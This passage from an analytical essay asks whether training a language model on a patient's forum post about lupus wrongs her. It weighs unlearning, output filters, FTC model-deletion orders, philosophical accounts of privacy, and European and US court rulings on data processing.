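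A model retrained without Maria's post could still predict her illness from her symptoms. Bogen and colleagues give a similar example. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still produce something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures include holiday photographs from Disney parks.

The owner could instead leave the weights alone and add an output filter, a separate program that blocks any answer linking Maria with lupus. Users of the chat window would no longer see her diagnosis, but the model would still contain whatever it learned from her post. The owner may also need to keep a record of Maria's name and illness so that the filter can detect them. The filter will miss paraphrases if it is too narrow and block answers about other people called Maria if it is too broad.

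Neither measure controls what people do with answers that get through. A harmless-looking reply about which symptoms make shift work difficult could help an employer decide not to hire her. To prevent that, the owner would have to anticipate how each answer might be used.

Filters and partial removal can still help, and Bogen and colleagues accept that they may be enough for some purposes. If Maria objects that the owner used her post without her consent, removing it and retraining could fully resolve her complaint, even if the new model can still guess her illness from other people's data. If she mainly fears that strangers will read her diagnosis, a good filter may help her more than retraining would.

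The law has accepted suppression before. In a 2019 case, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results about a person from users in the EU, without necessarily erasing the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge output filters similarly, by asking whether the effort was reasonable and how hard it is to extract the information afterwards. The European Commission's proposed reform takes a related approach to sensitive data that a company can't remove from a model without disproportionate effort.

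The comparison with search engines works only for a model that stays on its owner's servers, where every user has to go through the filter, just as everyone who searches has to go through Google. Suppression also doesn't answer the objection that the model shouldn't have been trained on Maria's data at all, because the resulting model stays in use.

### Orders to destroy whole models

Regulators can avoid the difficulties of unlearning by ordering a company to delete the entire model. US lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. Bogen and colleagues think it would be extreme to delete a model whenever one person asks for erasure, since a model is usually trained on data from thousands of people or more. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered model deletion against companies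 that misused many people's data.

The remedy became prominent with the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Its partner offered Facebook users a personality quiz and told them it would not collect their names or other identifying information. It collected identifying information anyway from the roughly 250,000 to 270,000 Americans who took part, along with data about tens of millions of their Facebook friends. The consultancy wanted the data to predict voters' personalities. Deleting only the data would have left it with the means to make those predictions, so the FTC's 2019 order also covered any algorithms or equations derived from the data.

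Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photographs. It extracted millions of faces from users' pictures and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it offered to business customers. The FTC charged that the company had misled many users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and that it had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photographs, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

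In 2022 the FTC and the US Justice Department settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app for children as young as eight had collected details such as weight, food intake and physical activity without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies had to delete the illegally collected data, destroy any models or algorithms built with it and pay $1.5 million.

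The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to flag people it suspected of theft. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of the customers it flagged. The FTC's 2023 settlement banned the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

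FTC commissioners justified these orders mainly by what the companies stood to gain. Rohit Chopra wrote of the Everalbum case that earlier settlements had let companies keep technology that owed much of its value to ill-gotten data. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued in 2021 that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from it or from any algorithm built with it. This reasoning doesn't depend on memorisation, because a model that had memorised nothing would have been just as valuable to its owner. The FTC did not have to show that anyone could extract a child's weight or a user's face from the models.

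The orders are therefore weak evidence on whether training harmed anyone beyond what the companies had already done. In the Cambridge Analytica and Kurbo cases, the companies built their models from data they had collected unlawfully. Rite Aid harmed its customers through the way it used its system. Everalbum comes closest to Maria's case, because its users had willingly given it their photographs to store and it later trained models on them. But the FTC's case rested on what the company had told its users. A forum owner that had made no promises about training might not have deceived anyone.

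No court has tested the remedy in these four cases, because three ended in settlements and Cambridge Analytica, which was already bankrupt, did not contest the complaint. The FTC has continued to use similar terms. In January 2025 it finalised an order requiring Gravy Analytics, which sold people's location data, to delete its historic data and the products it had developed from that data. Under the GDPR, whether unlawful training makes later use of a model unlawful depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data.

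In her 2022 article *Algorithmic Destruction*, the law professor Tiffany Li gives a different reason for looking beyond the stored data. She calls the lasting imprint that a person's data leaves on a trained model an "algorithmic shadow". Deleting the data doesn't remove the shadow, so in her view a right to erasure that covers only databases leaves part of the privacy loss in place. Her concern is much closer to Maria's complaint than the FTC's concern with profits is.

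Li nevertheless doubts that destroying models is a good general remedy for algorithmic shadows. Destroying a model removes the shadow, but the loss to the company may be unrelated to how much the model had retained about any one person. It could also hurt small companies more than large ones, because a start-up may have only one model, while a large company can afford to train a replacement.

The measurements of memorisation support her concern about fit. If a post has left only a faint trace, destroying the model to remove it would also deprive other patients of something they use. The case for destruction is stronger when the model can repeat a post word for word, especially if unlearning has failed. But the remedy may then come too late, because an order can make the forum's owner delete its own copy of the weights but not the copies that other people have already downloaded.

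## Whether training wrongs a person when nothing leaks

Suppose the forum's owner stored Maria's post lawfully and trained a model on it in 2026, along with a million other posts. The post changed the weights slightly. No employee read it while preparing the corpus, and the weights will never leave the owner's servers. Nobody will extract her words or her diagnosis, or find out that her post was in the corpus. The owner didn't ask Maria about the training, and she would have refused.

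On these assumptions, Maria is no worse off than if the owner had only kept storing the post. If she has a complaint about the training, it must be that the owner wronged her without harming her, as the neighbour did by secretly reading her letters. But the neighbour learned what the letters said, while nobody learns anything as a result of the training.

### Privacy as access

On an access account, people lose privacy only when someone obtains information about them. Macnish (2018) defends this view in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* with the example of a diary left in a coffee shop. Its owner comes back half an hour later and finds it on the table of a stranger, who has kept it safe and hasn't opened it. The owner had no control over the diary for those 30 minutes, but Macnish thinks he lost no privacy, because nobody read it.

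Other patients read Maria's post in 2014, as she intended, but in 2026 only a program processes it. In 2005, during a controversy over government screening of phone calls and emails, the American judge Richard Posner argued that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy" (quoted in Müller 2009, *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*). His reason, given in another piece, was that "a computer program is not a sentient being" (quoted on the writer Cathy Young's blog, 2006). He accepted that legal limits apply once an intelligence officer wants to examine what the program has found.

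Müller replies with a dilemma. If the machine understands what it analyses, it breaches privacy as a human reader would. If it doesn't, a person has to check the results before anyone can act on them, and that person breaches privacy. This is a good argument against a program that searches phone calls for suspects, because its purpose is to pick out individuals for an investigator. It is much weaker against training, since nobody has to look at Maria's post afterwards.

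That leaves the possibility that the model itself understands. Müller wrote that almost everyone agreed the computers of the time did not. People now dispute whether language models do. But even if a finished model understands what its users type, it doesn't follow that anything understood Maria's post during training. The program measured how badly the model predicted her words and adjusted the model's weights. If the model can't recall the post afterwards, it is at most like a reader who immediately forgets the page.

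Macnish assumes that access means access by a human, and leaves open whether automated access counts. If it does, he notes, US intelligence agencies violated the privacy of everyone whose data their programs searched. Training on Maria's post would then also be a violation, but apparently running a spam filter over her email would be too. An access theorist who wants to condemn training but not spam filters must identify some further difference between them, such as their purpose.

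*Surveillance by Algorithm*, by Schneier, reports that James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, compared the intelligence agencies' stores of data to a library where most of the books stay on the shelves. The comparison suits storage better than training, because a training program goes through every post in the corpus. An access theorist who wants to excuse training therefore has to rely on Posner's claim that only sentient readers count.

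Posner's own position may also have depended on more than access. According to a critical review in The New York Review of Books, he thought computer analysis of phone calls did people little harm as long as they knew it was used only to look for terrorists. That condition concerns the purpose of the analysis and what people know about it, and neither would matter if access were all that counted.

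Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021), in *Too Much Info*, offer a counterexample to access accounts. Smith secretly taps his neighbour Jones's telephone, but Jones is on holiday for months and never uses it, so Smith hears nothing. Most people would still say Smith has violated Jones's right to privacy, and an access account can't explain why. The example is persuasive, but it helps Maria less than it might seem to, because Smith was trying to listen to Jones, while the forum's owner wasn't trying to find out anything about Maria.

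Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, observes that critics of control accounts rarely try to explain why those accounts seem plausible. Macnish is an exception. He thinks losing control of information can be harmful without any loss of privacy, and is sometimes more harmful than losing privacy. In one version of his example, a stranger who hasn't read a public figure's diary pretends she has and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. The owner loses his sense of security even though his privacy is intact.

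Macnish adds that whoever controls the diary can profit from reading it, while any harm falls on the diary's owner. Similarly, the forum's owner decides what to do with Maria's post and keeps the revenue. It has been in that position since 2014, so training makes her more vulnerable only if it creates a new risk, such as a model that might repeat the post, and the hard case excludes that. If Maria hears about the training and can't tell whether the model will repeat her diagnosis, she may worry or stop posting. Either would be a real harm, though reliable evidence that nothing can leak might relieve it.

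### Privacy as control

On control accounts, the wiretap violates Jones's privacy because he has lost control over who can hear his calls. Training on Maria's post against her wishes may also violate her privacy, depending on what she is entitled to control.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt defend a right to control *access*. On their definition, a person loses the relevant control when someone tries to access the information and the person can't prevent it, and the right is violated only if another agent is responsible for that loss. They designed the definition to answer an objection from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Right to Privacy* (1975). Thomson imagines a neighbour who invents a device that can see through walls. The people next door have lost control, because closing the door no longer stops him from looking, but in her view he doesn't violate their right to privacy until he points the device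 at their house. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt agree that merely being able to look doesn't violate the right.

Their answer to Thomson weakens Maria's complaint. She already gave the owner her post, and training isn't an attempt to get at anything more. So training may not count as a wrong under a leading control account.

A wider right to privacy would cover training even when nothing leaks. The philosopher Adam Moore, whom Mainz and Uhrenfeldt quote, defines privacy as a right to control both access to personal information and uses of it. Moore also describes someone who uses an X-ray device to look into another person's safe and immediately forgets what was there. He thinks this still violates privacy, because the viewer crossed a boundary without justification. If he is right, training on Maria's data isn't excused just because the model retains nothing about her.

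But a right to control every use covers too much. The owner uses Maria's post when it makes a backup, counts how many posts mention lupus, or checks the archive for spam. If each of these violates her privacy whenever she objects, the term "privacy violation" no longer distinguishes serious intrusions from routine administration. A defender could limit the right to important uses, but would then need to explain what makes a use important when it reveals nothing and changes nothing for her.

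Philosophers also disagree about whether any control account can work. *A Dilemma for Privacy as Control* (2020) argues that control theorists can answer either of two known counterexamples, but not both. Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, proposes a different kind of control, borrowed from debates about moral responsibility. Roughly, it depends on whether a person is the right kind of source of the information that reaches others. On that view, Maria loses privacy only if information about her reaches someone, so it matters whether training is a flow of information.

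### Whether training is a flow of information

According to the theory of contextual integrity, every social setting has norms about who may share what information with whom, and a flow of information that breaches those norms violates privacy. The theory doesn't require that the information be secret or that the person control it. Nissenbaum (2004) proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, where people have already let others see them. The same problem arises with a public forum post, which the poster has already let others read.

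*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow by five parameters. The table applies them to Maria's post.

| Parameter | Maria posts in 2014 | The owner trains in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maria | The forum's owner |
| Recipient | Other patients | Unclear |
| Subject | Maria | Maria |
| Type of information | Her diagnosis and symptoms | The same text |
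| Terms of transmission | Given freely, in the hope of support | Taken without asking, to build a product |

*Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024) explains that changing any one parameter creates a new flow, which may breach a norm. Here the sender and the terms have changed. The owner can't dismiss this by pointing out that the post was public. Nissenbaum discusses a similar defence of video cameras, that any passer-by could see the people being filmed. People can see a passer-by looking at them but can't see who is watching through a camera, so the terms are different.

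The difficulty is the recipient. Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from party to party, and training has three steps that might qualify:

- **Copying the post into the corpus.** The text stays within one company. If the owner sent the archive to an outside developer, there would be a new recipient and a clear flow, even if the developer's model never leaked.
- **Adjusting the weights.** A file of numbers is not a party. Nissenbaum's recipients are people or organisations acting in social roles, such as doctors and teachers.
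- **Answering users.** Users receive answers that many posts have shaped, but in the hard case they receive nothing about Maria.

Brown and colleagues argue that training a public model on text that people didn't mean to make that public violates the writers' original privacy expectations. This is convincing when the model's users might obtain the text, but less so when they can't, because the text has not become any more public.

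One could try to rescue the argument by separating the owner's roles. Nissenbaum describes senders and recipients by the role they act in. A doctor who also sells insurance may know a patient's diagnosis as a doctor, but breaches a norm by using it to set the patient's premium. Similarly, the owner, as host of a support group, might hold Maria's post and pass it to itself as an AI developer. But unlike the doctor, the developer learns nothing about Maria and makes no decision about her.

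Some research avoids the problem by asking about use instead. *Position* (2025) describes a survey template in which people judge statements that a company collects a type of information for a certain purpose. Training fits this template easily. But the template's designers, including Nissenbaum, said they had simplified the theory to make the questions readable, and that a full application needs all five parameters. If people in such a survey disapprove of a use, that doesn't show that there was a flow.

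Even a new flow need not be wrong, because Nissenbaum judges norms partly by the purposes of the setting. A model that helps patients recognise lupus earlier serves the purposes of a support forum better than one that writes advertisements. Training on the same post could therefore be appropriate in one project and inappropriate in another. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* objects that this complexity favours well-funded companies in court. Their lawyers could argue at length, for example, about whether a company can be its own recipient.

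### Secondary use and thwarted expectations

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the law professor Daniel Solove sorts privacy problems into four groups rather than looking for one definition: collecting information, processing it, spreading it and invading people's private affairs. The processing group includes secondary use, which means using information without the person's consent for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected. This can happen without anyone disclosing the information or any new party receiving it.

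This fits the hard case better than any of the accounts above, because the owner collected Maria's post to run a support forum and then used it to build a language model. The idea is also much older than language models. Müller quotes a 1973 report to the US Secretary of Health, according to which people must have a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another.

Müller gives the example of a phone company that stores call records to prepare bills. Customers who permit this have not permitted any other analysis, so a new analysis needs new permission. Yet Müller also writes that privacy is violated only if someone understands the information. The two claims conflict when, as in Maria's case, a program carries out the new analysis and nobody looks at the results.

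Solove classifies training as a secondary use, which explains why lawful collection doesn't automatically justify it. But counting lupus posts for an annual report is also a secondary use, so the label doesn't establish how serious training is. Showing that training wrongs Maria requires a further argument.

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), Danielle Citron and Solove argue that the law should recognise more than lost money and damaged reputations. They include harms to autonomy, such as thwarted expectations about how a company will use data and a loss of control over it. On this broader view, training could harm Maria even though it changes nothing else in her life. They also argue that courts shouldn't always require proof of harm, particularly when a lawsuit serves mainly to deter companies. This matters for who may sue in the United States.

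However, expectations are a weak basis for the complaint. In 2014 Maria probably had no expectations about language models. More recently, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 90% of the public opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent. But if the harm is only the surprise, a company could avoid it by announcing that it will train on everything. Maria's claim would be stronger if it rested on what she is entitled to expect, which again raises the question of what she is owed.

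### Forced contribution

Whether or not this counts as a privacy problem, Maria could object that the owner used something of hers to make a product without giving her a choice. Suppose a neighbour borrows her bicycle every night, earns money delivering parcels on it and returns it in perfect condition before she wakes. He has still wronged her, even though she loses nothing and never finds out.

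Appropriation has a narrower meaning in law, typically the use of a person's name or likeness for someone else's benefit. A model that never mentions Maria doesn't do that. Her claim has to be that she is entitled to a say in whether her account of her illness is used for training.

The bicycle is an imperfect comparison because it belongs to Maria alone, and nobody else can ride it while the neighbour does. She gave the post to the forum, and training a model on it doesn't stop her or anyone else from using it.

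The complaint also isn't specific to personal data. If Maria had posted a bread recipe on the same day, the owner would have used that without her consent too. If the two uses are equally wrong, the problem is one of copyright or payment for work. Maria could answer that she has a stronger claim over an account of her own body than over a recipe. That seems plausible, but it needs a separate defence, because the model uses both texts in the same way and reveals nothing from either.

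The owner could reply that it gained almost nothing from Maria in particular, because leaving out her post would have produced practically the same model. If it had used differential privacy, it could also point to a mathematical limit on how much her post could affect the model.

Small effects can add up to a wrong. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom makes the pain of each of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse. Together they cause agony, and Parfit rejected the excuse that no single torturer makes a noticeable difference. The forum's owner has even less of an excuse, since it uses all million posts itself. A bank that takes one cent from each of 100 million accounts has taken a million dollars, and it can't excuse this by pointing out that each account lost only a cent.

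But the bank's customers each lose a cent, while the forum's members still have their posts. Adding up the members' contributions shows that the owner gains a lot, but it doesn't show that the members lose anything. They might lose something if patients ask the model for advice and stop visiting the forum, or if the model gets better at inferring strangers' illnesses from what they write. Those losses would come from building and using the model, and would have to be weighed against its benefits to patients.

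If Maria's claim is about permission, she doesn't have to show a loss. Someone who casts her vote without her permission wrongs her, even though it almost certainly doesn't change the election. The size of the effect therefore can't settle whether training on her post wrongs her. But everyone agrees that only Maria may cast her vote, while the two sides dispute whether she has a similar claim over later uses of her post.

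**People learn from what they read.** A nurse who reads the forum for years will learn how patients describe lupus, and may treat her own patients better as a result. She needs nobody's permission to learn this, and she may be paid for work that draws on it. If she remembers nothing about Maria, it is hard to see how her learning wrongs Maria. The owner could say that its model learns in the same way.

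Critics of training usually reply that scale makes a difference. No nurse can read a million posts in a week, and nobody can copy what she has learned onto thousands of computers. A company that can do both may gain a great deal of power over the people whose writing it used, who have no practical way to bargain with it. This is a serious concern about fairness, but it works better as a privacy argument when the machine keeps information about individuals, as a network of cameras does. In the hard case, the model keeps nothing usable about Maria, however many other posts it trained on.

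A better reply is that Maria invited readers to learn from her post but invited nothing more. The nurse is part of the audience she wrote for. If Maria had deleted the post or sent it as a private message, an employee who read it to learn from it would have gone beyond that invitation. The comparison with reading therefore gives some support to training on posts that are still public, and much less to training on deleted posts and private messages.

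### Harm from a chain of lawful steps

Each of these arguments is about training on its own. KC and colleagues argue that considering training alone can miss harms that arise only from several steps together. They compare such a harm to gossip, where a secret can reach the wrong person through conversations that may each seem ordinary. Someone tells a friend a secret, the friend mentions it at dinner, and a guest repeats it to the first person's employer.

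They call a privacy harm compositional when it meets three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful on its own.
2. Each step is necessary, so without it the information would not have reached the point where it caused harm.
3. The whole chain takes information out of the setting where the person shared it, breaks that setting's norms or a legal rule protecting the information, and has a real effect on the person.

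In their main example, X has survived cancer and has a legal right not to declare the past diagnosis to insurers. X switches on a chatbot's memory feature and tells it about a fear of the cancer returning. Later, X asks the same chatbot to help with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft answers never mention cancer, but they refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits them, and the insurer's software rates X as a higher risk. The insurer never sees the conversation, but X still loses the protection the law provided.

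The example shows how information can do damage without anyone repeating it word for word. But it involves a memory feature rather than the model's weights, so we can learn little about training from it. The paper's appendix, which is supposed to set out the example in full, instead describes a person with terminal cancer and an insurer whose AI system has direct or indirect access to the chatbot's model or memory. That version is closer to training, but it is much less obvious that every step would be lawful.

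KC and colleagues concede two objections to the main example. The chatbot's reuse of the notes might already breach purpose limitation, and the insurer's rating might breach the law protecting cancer survivors if that law covers indirect signs of the illness. If either objection is right, one of the steps was unlawful and the harm isn't compositional by their definition. They reply that an investigator would still have to reconstruct the whole chain to see the problem. That is a good reason to examine chains of processing, but it doesn't show that the example meets the first condition.

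Maria's hard case more clearly falls outside the definition. Training on her post has no real effect on her, so it doesn't meet the third condition. Even if the model later contributed to a bad decision about her, the second condition would be met only if leaving out her post would have prevented that decision. A model that learned about lupus from thousands of other patients would probably have produced the same result.

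The paper's middle position is that memorisation always needs a legal justification but does more harm as the information becomes more accessible. This avoids treating a model that might leak as if it had already leaked. But the GDPR requires a legal basis even for harmless processing, so needing a justification doesn't show that training has wronged anyone. The position also applies only to memorisation, not to all training. If the model hasn't memorised Maria's post, the position gives her grounds to complain only if the owner had no legal basis for using her data.

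## How courts decide that a stage of data handling is a separate interference

Under European human-rights law, Maria has to show only that training interfered with a protected right, not that it harmed her. It is harder to decide whether a new operation on data that someone already holds is a separate interference. Two courts have addressed this question, mostly in cases about police and intelligence files. The European Court of Human Rights applies Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The EU's Court of Justice applies EU law, including the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection.

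### Files that nobody reads

Torsten Leander lost a temporary job at a Swedish naval museum after a security check that drew on a secret register kept by the police. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987, paragraph 48), the European Court of Human Rights held that storing and releasing the information, coupled with a refusal to let him refute it, amounted to an interference. The court still ruled against him because it accepted that national security justified the check.

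Later judgments cite that paragraph for the rule that storage alone is an interference, although in Leander's case the police had also released the information. *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000) is a clearer example. In 1981 a woman at the Soviet embassy in Bern telephoned Hermann Amann, a businessman, to order a hair-removal device. The Swiss authorities intercepted the call and filled out an index card describing him as a contact with the embassy. The government argued that the card had never inconvenienced him and that probably no third party had consulted it. The court still found an interference (paragraphs 69–70). It held that any later use of the information did not affect that finding, and it declined to speculate about whether the information was sensitive.

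The court decided only that leaving a file unused doesn't excuse keeping it. The forum's owner might argue that, because storage already interferes with Maria's privacy, later uses can't add to the interference, but the court did not decide that.

Maria's post could still fall under Article 8 even though it was public. In *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v Sweden* (2006), the same court held that even public information falls under Article 8 once the authorities systematically collect and store it.

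In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the court also considered how stored material might be used in the future. British police had taken fingerprints and cell samples from an 11-year-old boy arrested for attempted robbery and from Michael Marper, arrested for harassing his partner. The boy was acquitted and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper, but the police kept the fingerprints, the samples and the DNA profiles made from them. The judges unanimously found a violation. They wrote in paragraph 71 that people could legitimately worry about future uses of such material, because genetics and information technology were changing too fast for anyone to predict what it might reveal.

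The British government had argued that a DNA profile was only a sequence of numbers, which few people could interpret and only with a computer. A developer could make much the same argument about a model's weights. The court answered in paragraph 75 that profiles contain substantial amounts of unique personal data, and that automated processing lets the police do far more than identify someone, for example by searching for relatives. It also considered the profiles separately from the samples they came from. So converting a record into numbers does not take it outside Article 8. But a DNA profile describes one person, whereas the owner's weights combine the effects of a million posts, and lawyers dispute whether weights are personal data.

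### When access or examination adds something

A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. The Court of Justice struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It held that the companies' retention of the records was an interference in itself (paragraph 34) and that access by national authorities was a further interference (paragraph 35). As in Amann's case, people did not have to show that the information was sensitive or that they had been inconvenienced (paragraph 33).

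Access gave the records to someone new, which training by the forum's owner doesn't do, so this part of the judgment helps Maria only by analogy. In paragraph 36, the court held that the directive also interfered with the right to data protection, simply because it provided for the processing of personal data. Like the GDPR's definition of processing, that test is too broad to distinguish training from storage.

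The Human Rights Court had to divide a longer process in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), which concerned Britain's bulk interception of communications. Paragraph 325 lists four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and initially retains them.
2. It applies selectors, such as an email address, to find the ones it wants.
3. Analysts examine the selected material.
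4. The agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them.

Article 8 applies at every stage, but the interference grows as the process continues. The court said in paragraph 330 that intercepting communications and immediately discarding them is not a particularly significant interference. The need for safeguards is greatest when analysts examine information about a particular person. The court used the same reasoning in a companion case about Swedish surveillance, *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*.

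The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises this approach as a retreat. In 2018, a smaller panel of the same court had treated access as a separate and further interference, but the larger panel instead described an interference that increases by degrees. The choice could matter for Maria. If training is a separate interference, it needs its own justification. If it only deepens an existing one, a court might ask whether the safeguards for the whole process are good enough. The two approaches differ less in practice than this suggests, because paragraph 350 also requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage.

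### Automated analysis with no human reader

A French law allowed the authorities to make communications companies run an automated analysis of all their users' traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this analysis interfered with users' rights regardless of how anyone used the data afterwards, and that it was separate from any later collection of data about the people it flagged (paragraphs 172–173). The ruling is nearly the opposite of Posner's view that processing by a machine can't invade privacy.

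The court called the interference particularly serious because the analysis covered everyone, including people with no connection to terrorism (paragraph 174). It allowed such analysis only while a state faced a serious threat to national security that was genuine and present or foreseeable (paragraph 177). It also required a person to re-examine each positive result before the authorities acted against an individual (paragraph 182).

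In a later case brought by the same campaign group, the court ruled in 2024 that a French anti-piracy authority could obtain the identities behind certain internet addresses, subject to conditions. For people suspected of repeated infringement, however, a court or independent body had to give approval before officials could link a person's identity to the titles of the works they had shared. Although the authority already had both pieces of information, linking them needed its own check because together they could reveal much more about someone's private life than either piece alone.

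*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) addresses machine learning directly, but more narrowly. EU rules require airlines to send passenger records to national units, which compare them with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court of Justice held in paragraph 194 that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court also reasoned in paragraph 195 that it might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could leave that passenger without an effective way to challenge the result. Even without self-learning systems, human reviewers in 2018 and 2019 rejected the automated match for at least five of every six people flagged.

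*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, reads this passage as aimed at limiting self-learning algorithms in passenger screening. The passage is weak support for treating training as a separate interference, because the court was interpreting a word in one directive and was concerned with how the system would judge passengers, not with what learning from their records did to them. The ban might not cover a model that engineers trained once, tested and then left unchanged.

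### Applying the courts' reasons to training

The European Court of Human Rights has treated a change of purpose as one reason to find an interference. In *M.S. v. Sweden* (1997), a clinic sent a patient's records to a social insurance office that was assessing her claim for compensation. The court found an interference, noting in paragraph 35 that the clinic had collected the information for treatment and disclosed it for a different purpose. The court's guide to data protection cases also lists purpose among the requirements for showing that an interference was necessary. Training on Maria's post is also a change of purpose, but it doesn't lead anyone to read the post, whereas the clinic's disclosure led new officials to read the patient's file.

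Training gives the owner a new capability, a system that might repeat Maria's words or reveal a fact about her to someone who doesn't know where to look. Even if tests find no leak, future techniques might expose one. The court had this worry in Marper's case, and it applied to ChatGPT before the 2023 attack. An owner that used differential privacy would have a better answer to it than the British police had, but only if the guarantee was strong and covered everything written about Maria.

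**Persistence.** The British police wanted to keep samples from unconvicted people indefinitely. The owner's weights can likewise outlast the post. The comparison is strong if the model has memorised the post. If it hasn't, what remains is a model Maria helped to build rather than a record of her.

The French automated analysis is the practice in these judgments that most resembles training. In both, a program goes through everyone's data, and people may never learn that it processed theirs. The court found that the analysis was an interference even before the program flagged anyone. A government agency that trained a model on its citizens' posts would struggle to argue that training added no interference beyond storing them.

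The analogy is imperfect because the French program tested each person's data against criteria to find suspects, whereas training uses each post to adjust a shared set of weights and makes no decision about the person who wrote it. In the British surveillance case, the interference grew as the agency narrowed its focus from a mass of communications to particular people. Training goes from particular people's posts to general patterns, so by that measure it would be a fairly mild interference for most people, but much more serious for someone whose post the model can reproduce.

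Another difficulty is that the forum's owner is a private company. The Convention binds states, and the Charter binds EU institutions and member states when they apply EU law, so Maria can't simply bring an Article 8 claim against the company. A state may have a duty to protect her from the company, and the GDPR gives her rights against it. A GDPR dispute would be about the owner's legal basis, its purposes and the balance between its interests and hers.

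In *Google Spain* (2014), which involved a private company and information that was already public, the Court of Justice held that a search engine's processing of personal data was additional to what the publishers of the original pages had done (paragraph 35). It also found that a search for someone's name could seriously interfere with that person's rights by giving strangers a structured overview of their life (paragraph 80). For a model that answers questions about Maria by name, this is probably a better precedent than the surveillance cases. It is much less useful for a model that can't reveal anything about her, because the court was concerned with what the public could find.

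### An unread file in a US federal court

US federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury. Showing that a company broke a law isn't enough by itself.

TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared consumers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom US businesses may not deal. It put an alert in the file of anyone whose first and last names matched. A dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing his alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could seek damages over the company's failure to follow reasonable procedures, because TransUnion had sent misleading reports about them to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their files had stayed inside the company.

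According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the court compared an undisclosed file to a defamatory letter that nobody sends. It also held that a risk of future disclosure did not by itself justify damages, though a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may justify an order to prevent the harm. Four of the nine justices dissented. In the main dissent, Clarence Thomas argued that people should be able to sue when a company violates a right Congress gave them individually.

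Amann's card and TransUnion's alerts on 6,332 consumers each associated someone with a threat to the state, and there was no proof that an outsider had read them. The European Court of Human Rights declared that creating and keeping Amann's card had violated a right, but it awarded him no money for non-financial damage because it considered that finding sufficient. The consumers lost their damages, and the court in their case did not declare that creating and keeping the alerts had violated a right.

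Maria would therefore have great difficulty getting damages in a US federal court for training that never exposes her post. A federal appeals court made her position harder in 2025 with *Popa v. Microsoft*, a case about software that recorded how a shopper used a pet supplies website. The court found that the shopper lacked standing because the recording was not close enough to the invasions of privacy that American courts have traditionally recognised. Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026) reports that courts have since continued to require facts showing the disclosure of "highly offensive" information. A diagnosis might qualify, but Maria would still need to show that it was disclosed.

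### Wiretap claims and the ability to train

Plaintiffs have had more success with wiretap laws, especially the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). Section 631 forbids outsiders to read or learn the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. A company is a party to any call made to it, so it isn't eavesdropping when it listens. These cases therefore often depend on whether the court treats the company's software supplier as part of the company or as an outsider.

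In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon sued over a Google product that transcribes calls and can suggest replies to the person answering. Google argued that it merely supplied a tool. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* describes the two tests that courts had used. Under the extension test, a supplier is an outsider only if it uses the calls for its own purposes, while under the capability test it only has to be able to use them that way.

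The judge chose the capability test and let the case proceed on 10 February 2025. Section 631 has a separate clause against using intercepted information, so she reasoned that courts shouldn't add a use requirement to the clause about reading it. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that she also rejected Google's argument that it had not trained its model on the data.

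The callers didn't need to show that training had changed a model or put them at risk. Google's ability to train on the calls helped establish that it was an outsider while the calls were taking place, so the alleged violation was still the interception. The separate clause on use comes closer to treating training as a further act, but it covers only unlawfully obtained information.

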